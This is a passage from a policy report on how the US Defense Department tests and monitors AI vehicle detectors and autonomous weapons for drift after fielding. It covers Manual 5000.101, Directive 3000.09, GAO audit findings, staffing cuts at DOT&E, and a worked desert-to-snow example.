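The guidebook shares some of the manual's gaps. It leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the Department of Defense office responsible for the guidebook, describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging".

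A companion guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) followed in September. Its overview of department policy has entries for five documents, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, but none for Manual 5000.101, issued nine months earlier. A tester who started from that overview could miss the manual's requirements on drift.

The Pentagon's chief AI officer, the CDAO, also offers advice through testing frameworks and the Responsible AI toolkit. The frameworks, covered in about nine pages of the February guidebook, have four focus areas and emphasize how people and systems work together. The toolkit contains assessments and tools for checking a project against the department's five ethical principles for AI.

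The toolkit began as advice, but the manual makes parts of it more binding. A test strategy must show that the system follows the ethical principles, and the manual refers testers to the toolkit for the specifics. The two principles that matter for drift are reliability and governability. A "reliable" system has well-defined uses, and the department tests it within those uses throughout its service. A "governable" system can be disengaged or deactivated if it behaves in unintended ways. If a detector's defined use is "vehicles in open desert", using it over a forest departs from the reliability principle, even if nobody has measured its accuracy there.

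### Retesting weapons under Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, is binding but applies only to weapons. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It can cover remotely controlled drones if they are armed.

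The armed services must test any change to such a weapon after its initial operational test. They must also work with DOT&E and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to arrange monitoring that identifies when a change in the design or operating environment calls for more testing. DOT&E must set standards for collecting data after fielding. Manual 5000.101 cites the directive as part of its authority, so the two are meant to work together.

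The extra testing is meant to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will keep avoiding unintended attacks. Paul Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, notes that the earlier version used "ensure". The newer wording is weaker but more realistic, since no finite number of tests can guarantee how a model will behave in every kind of weather.

A new version of an autonomous weapon also needs senior approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval. Three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them before development,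 and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. This review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons or to several kinds of defensive system. Manual 5000.101 has no comparable step.

CSIS argues that people still read the directive as being about drones and missiles, although the software that chooses targets and directs those weapons increasingly makes the important decisions. It wants the definition to include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That definition would still exclude the Maven Smart System as long as a person has to order each strike.

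### Which documents are still in force

Both binding documents were still in force in the summer of 2026, but the directive was due for replacement:

| Document | Binding or advice | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Manual 5000.101 | Binding | Unchanged in July 2026 |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding | 2023 version in force in August 2026, with an update due in September |
| Guidebook on AI-enabled systems | Advice | Still on the acquisition policy log in June 2026 |
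| Guidebook on autonomous systems | Advice | On the department's acquisition website in February 2026 |
| CDAO frameworks | Advice | No known replacement |
| Responsible AI toolkit | Advice, with some force through the manual | Uncertain since January 2026 |

The dates for the manual and the directive come from the Department of War's lists *DoW Manuals & Publications* and *DoW Directives*. The policy log is the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. It also shows that the department replaced its process for setting military requirements in January 2026, so Directive 3000.09 now refers to the manual for a process that no longer exists.

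President Trump ordered the directive's replacement on 5 June 2026 in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). The memorandum gave the Secretary of War until 3 September to update the directive and required a review every year after that. Defence and intelligence officials had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, including methods for maintaining systems after fielding. It is unclear whether the department has issued the new directive or whether the testing methods are finished.

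The memorandum is meant to speed up the adoption of AI, but its definitions allow for checks after fielding. "Robustness" includes maintaining performance outside the intended conditions, and "controllability" means being able to monitor a system's results and correct it.

In a letter to the Secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid rewrite could compress testing. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change". The same article adds that the safeguards will depend heavily on the details of the new directive. Even with those details, outsiders may not be able to judge the effect, because the department has disclosed little about how it applies the existing directive (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026).

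The toolkit's standing is less certain. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Pentagon order in January 2026 implied that officials would reassess earlier restraints on AI. As of July, however, Manual 5000.101 still required programs to follow the ethical principles.

### A detector moved from desert to snow-covered forest

To see how these rules might work, suppose the Army has a detector that finds vehicles in video from unarmed drones. The detector passed its operational test in a desert, and in December a regional command wants to use it over a snow-covered forest.

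The monitoring plan should catch this move, since few changes of environment are larger. But someone has to tell the program manager, and the manual doesn't require the command to do so. The Army needs a new operational test if the manager's trigger is "any new climate", but can put the detector straight into use if the trigger is "precision below 50% for two weeks".

The independent test set may already hold some evidence. Suppose that it contains 800 vehicles, 40 of them in snow:

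| Part of the test set | Vehicles | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 760 | 608 | 80% |
| Snow | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| Whole set | 800 | 626 | 78% |

The figure for the whole set hides the problem, and the figure for snow has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The test agency has to decide whether 40 vehicles are enough, because the manual doesn't specify a number. The manual also doesn't determine whether 45% is acceptable, which depends on what the command wants the detector for.

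The agency must also evaluate the analysts. Suppose it showed 20 of them footage of a snowy forest, and 18 reported that the detector had wrongly boxed tree stumps, but only 4 noticed that it had missed vehicles. Finding this out fulfills the agency's duty. The agency could recommend training or a regular search of images in which the detector found nothing, but the manual doesn't require anyone to act on the result.

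Once the drones fly over the forest, almost any drift monitor will raise an alarm on the first day. The test organisations had to make that possible. The monitoring plan should specify who receives the alarm and what that person does next, but the manual requires neither. If a daily audit finds precision steady at 60%, nobody has to retest because the trigger is 50%, even though the detector may be missing more than half the vehicles.

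Rollback won't help, because the previous version was also trained on desert images. A "safer mode" might help, such as using the detector only over roads and clearings and marking the forest as unsearched. If the developer retrains the model on local images, the test plan must identify the tests to run afterward. A regression test on desert images would show whether the new version still works in the desert.

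So far, Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply, because the drones are unarmed. The same detector on a different drone would bring it in:

| Where the detector runs | What Directive 3000.09 adds |
|---|---|
| Unarmed surveillance drone | Nothing |
| Armed drone whose operator selects every target | Monitoring, and testing of changes |
| Armed drone that selects and attacks vehicles by itself | Monitoring, testing of changes and possibly a new senior review |

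Whether the drone that attacks by itself needs a new review depends on how officials worded the earlier approval. If they approved it for desert use, a snow-covered forest is clearly outside that approval. If they approved it for "land operations", the Army could argue that no new review is necessary, although the detector has the same trouble with snow either way.

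## How far the guidance is carried out

The best public evidence on whether programmes follow this guidance comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2026 it published one report on the department's Responsible AI effort and another on DOT&E. Both cover plans, staff and procedures, not the accuracy of any detector.

### What ten programmes said about monitoring

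GAO auditors asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each, including automatic target recognition and AI agents, for *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten, which include the Army, the Air Force, Special Operations Command and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces Maven's models.

The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Seven respondents said their system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment, and three did not know. Six had identified operational risks and four had not. Neither EconoTimes nor NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) links these answers to named organisations, so NGA could be among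 the seven that expected continuous monitoring or the three that did not know.

A "don't know" answer is less alarming for a project that is years from use, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage. The answer also doesn't necessarily mean that a project violates Manual 5000.101. The manual, which had been in force for six months when the survey began, requires a monitoring plan in every test strategy, but an early project may not have written its strategy yet. The manual would not cover an AI agent built on a language model.

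The seven positive answers are also weaker evidence than they look, because they were forecasts and "continuously monitored" could describe very different checks. A team that only counted its detector's daily detections could truthfully answer yes, although that count may not reveal a large loss of accuracy.

GAO warns against generalizing from the ten cases to the whole department, which had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026. Officials thought the real number was probably higher. Even if the auditors had drawn the ten cases at random, seven positive answers would be consistent with a true share from about 35% to 93%.

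In the survey, GAO was reviewing the department's Responsible AI guidance, not auditing compliance with the manual. The guidance includes six tenets from a 2021 memo that encourage oversight and real-time monitoring. Czyz described the tenets as a signal of what the department wanted, not as a binding instruction. Four respondents said their project's requirements did not match the tenets.

Two complaints in the survey are directly relevant to drift. The Marine Corps said Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where much military imagery has to stay. The Air Force said companies were not transparent about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models. Without information about the training data, a unit cannot compare its images with the training images, though it could still label a sample of the model's detections.

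### Three staff and 29 unfinished tasks

The Responsible AI Division, part of the CDAO's office, was supposed to speed up the adoption of AI by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for it, but by February 2026 only three were filled, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The CDAO had reported to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, when the department placed it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

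There are three people for 378 AI uses, or 126 uses each, but this ratio overstates their workload because the armed services and agencies are responsible for applying the guidance to their own systems. Officials from some of those organisations told GAO that better access to expertise, or to staff who knew the guidelines, would make it easier for them to follow the department's approach.

The organisations also lacked a regular place to compare experience, because the Responsible AI Working Council, which brings them together, did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. CDAO officials said other work had taken priority, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny reports that Air Force officials had trouble obtaining other organisations' practices during the gap, while they were building their own oversight structure. Manual 5000.101 took effect in December 2024, so the council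 was inactive for most of the manual's first eight months. A service that had found a good trigger for retesting a detector would have had one fewer way to share it.

The council has since resumed meeting, but it still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet. Most of the survey took place before the meetings resumed, so answers about monitoring might be better today.

The department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI contains 64 tasks, called lines of effort. In April 2026, CDAO records listed 29 of them (45%) as unfinished. This count doesn't show how much of the work on monitoring remains, because the tasks differ greatly in size. For example, appointing or hiring people to lead Responsible AI work, one of the first tasks organisations completed, counts the same as developing a new testing tool.

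GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The department agreed to both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October, GAO confirmed to NPR.

Three weeks later, on 13 November, the Department of War renamed the CDAO's office the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered that "super intelligence" replace "artificial intelligence" in federal usage. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports the department's statement that existing programmes will continue without interruption.

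It has become harder to find out who runs these programs. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's new website names only its chief, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy. An anonymous source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury was no longer the Maven Smart System's program director, and Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was. The manual makes the program manager responsible for setting the criteria for new tests after fielding. People inside the program presumably know who that is, but an outsider with evidence that a detector is failing would not know whom to tell.

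### Cuts to the operational testing office

DOT&E, which wrote the manual, has lost most of its civilian posts. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to reduce its staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the results, and an appendix gives the number of authorised civilian posts in each part of the office:

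| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The number of posts in May 2025 is uncertain. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 posts, 106 filled. The appendix may leave out some administrative posts. Depending on the starting figure, the office lost 66% or 76% of its posts within weeks and has since regained 15. Ten of those 15 went to space and cyber. Air and land warfare, the areas most likely to cover drones with image recognition, had a combined 33 posts before the cuts and 11 in January 2026.

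The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees also fell, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that some of the programmes removed had finished testing, others had been cancelled or merged, and DOT&E had decided that it no longer needed to oversee the rest.

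The remaining staff told GAO that, even with the shorter list, they had been given more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They said the loss of expertise made it more likely that weapons would reach the forces with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract, and a reduction in secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

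People whose office has just been cut have reasons to stress the damage, and GAO's summary presents the shortfalls as a risk without naming a weapon that had one. The complaint about expertise is still plausible for image recognition. The cuts don't stop the testing that the manual requires, because the armed services' own test agencies do most of it, but DOT&E oversees that testing. An officer there who knew little about detectors might approve a daily audit of detections as the only check, without realising that it cannot reveal vehicles the model missed.

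Some newer programmes may avoid this oversight. The department's middle tier of acquisition is a faster procurement route for prototypes and quick fielding. A letter to Hegseth from members of Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), cites GAO's finding that only 15 of about 110 efforts using this route were on DOT&E's list in February 2026. Staff feared that the armed services could use the route to avoid some operational tests.

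Hegseth said the reorganisation would save $300 million a year and make the office more efficient, and GAO found that it streamlined some processes. Former senior defence officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* thought the cuts could speed up fielding but might remove critical independent oversight.

The department can speed up testing without doing less of it. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations on weapons testing, including testing in repeated rounds and asking users for their views throughout. This approach would suit detectors, which developers retrain often. The department agreed fully with seven and partly with five. According to the letter to Hegseth, the department had addressed none of the recommendations by 12 August 2026.

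### What the January 2026 strategy says about speed and testing

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy, a six-page memo from Hegseth. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he writes that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He also orders the department to eliminate "blockers" to activities including data sharing, contracting, and test and evaluation.

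The sentence suggests that Hegseth sees testing policy as one of the obstacles, because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". He could instead want to remove whatever holds up testing, such as a lack of test images or secure computers.

The strategy also sets up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. DOT&E exists by law, but Manual 5000.101 is department policy, so the board could probably waive the manual's provisions on drift. It is unclear whether the board has done so for any detector.

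Other parts of the strategy could make drift easier to correct. The CDAO can order the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and anyone who refuses a CDAO request must justify the refusal within seven days. This rule might have helped the Maven team get imagery from the Navy's patrol aircraft sooner, but only if someone had stopped the crews from wiping the drives. The strategy also requires systems whose components can be replaced without the main contractor's help, which should make it easier to replace a failing detector.

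A separate target, aimed at general-purpose models rather than conventional detectors, is to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. If a unit used one of these models to find vehicles in drone video, testers would have at most a month to test each new version on desert, forest and snow scenes before it reached users. Manual 5000.101 would not require this testing, because it excludes generative AI.

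Hegseth wants to judge AI projects by how quickly they reach users, how much people use them and how they affect missions, and to base future funding mainly on use and effect. Usage figures would have shown Maven's failure in Somalia, because the operators there disconnected it. They would be much less likely to reveal a fall in recall, because a detector that starts to miss half the vehicles gives analysts fewer boxes to check, and they may prefer it.

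### Fielding an imperfect detector

A detector can be worth fielding before it is fully ready. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles pass through a snowy district during the winter, and that analysts working alone would find 500 of them. A detector trained in the desert finds only 40% of the vehicles. If the analysts keep searching as before, and the detector is as likely to find the vehicles they miss as the ones they find, it adds 200 of the other 500, for a total of 700. If the unit held the detector back until spring, it would miss those 200 vehicles.

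Early use also supplies images that a developer can't easily get otherwise. The models sent to help Ukraine in 2022 recovered only after the suppliers retrained them on new imagery from the war. If a developer waited for a complete set of snow scenes, the war might end first. Colonel Cukor was therefore partly right to argue that Maven had to learn in real operations.

But the benefit depends on what the analysts do. If they rely on the detector and stop searching for themselves, the same model reduces the number of vehicles found from 500 to 400. The consequences of a mistake matter too. An analyst can reject a false detection in a few seconds, but nobody has that chance when a drone attacks without a person's approval.

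The images are useful only if someone keeps and labels them, including some where the detector found nothing. Hegseth's strategy promises feedback from operators within days, but most of it will be about false detections, because operators notice few of the detector's misses.

Most of these checks, such as a daily audit of 50 detections or a weekly search of randomly chosen images, don't delay fielding because they start once the detector is in use. Testing before deployment does take time, and commanders can reasonably disagree about how much of it to do in a war. Shortening it makes the later checks more important, because the unit will then discover in the field problems that testers would have found beforehand.

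### Accreditation of Maven's models

NGA took over Maven's work on imagery in January 2023. In 2024 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT (intelligence from imagery and maps) AI Models, or AGAIM. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the aim was a government standard for assessing how robust and reliable computer-vision models are.

Accreditation examines the methods and robustness of a programme's procedures for developing and testing a model, according to NGA's launch announcement (2024). Good procedures make a good model more likely, but a developer could follow them carefully with desert images and still produce a detector that fails in a forest. A user would therefore also need to know which conditions the tests covered.

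NGA has since opened the process to companies. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes a 90-day process for validating their algorithms, which could give firms an advantage in competing for contracts. According to the article, accredited models count as vetted for operational use. NGA's own models reach military users through Maven, but it is unclear whether the detectors now running there have been accredited.

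A supplier that retrained its model and sent out a new version every week would produce about 13 versions in the 90 days needed to accredit one. Users would always have an old model if every version needed a full review, but if the first approval covered all later versions, it would provide little evidence about the one in use. A short set of automatic tests for each update, with a full review after a larger change such as a move to a new climate, would avoid both problems.

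### The missing record of accuracy over time

An outsider would need a record of one fielded detector's accuracy over time to judge whether the guidance works. The record would have to give recall and precision for each month and region, note every change of model version, and explain how people chose and labelled the images. The scattered percentages published for Maven do not amount to such a record.

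The department has good reason to keep parts of a full record secret, since an enemy could exploit the knowledge that, for example, a detector finds only a third of the vehicles in snow. But it could still publish how many of its fielded detectors it checks, how often it checks them, and how many it has retrained or withdrawn.

DOT&E's annual reports to Congress would be a natural place for such figures, but by 31 July 2026 all the unclassified reports had disappeared from its website. In its letter, Senator Warren's office asked Hegseth to restore them and pointed out that the law requires an unclassified version whenever DOT&E submits a classified or restricted report.
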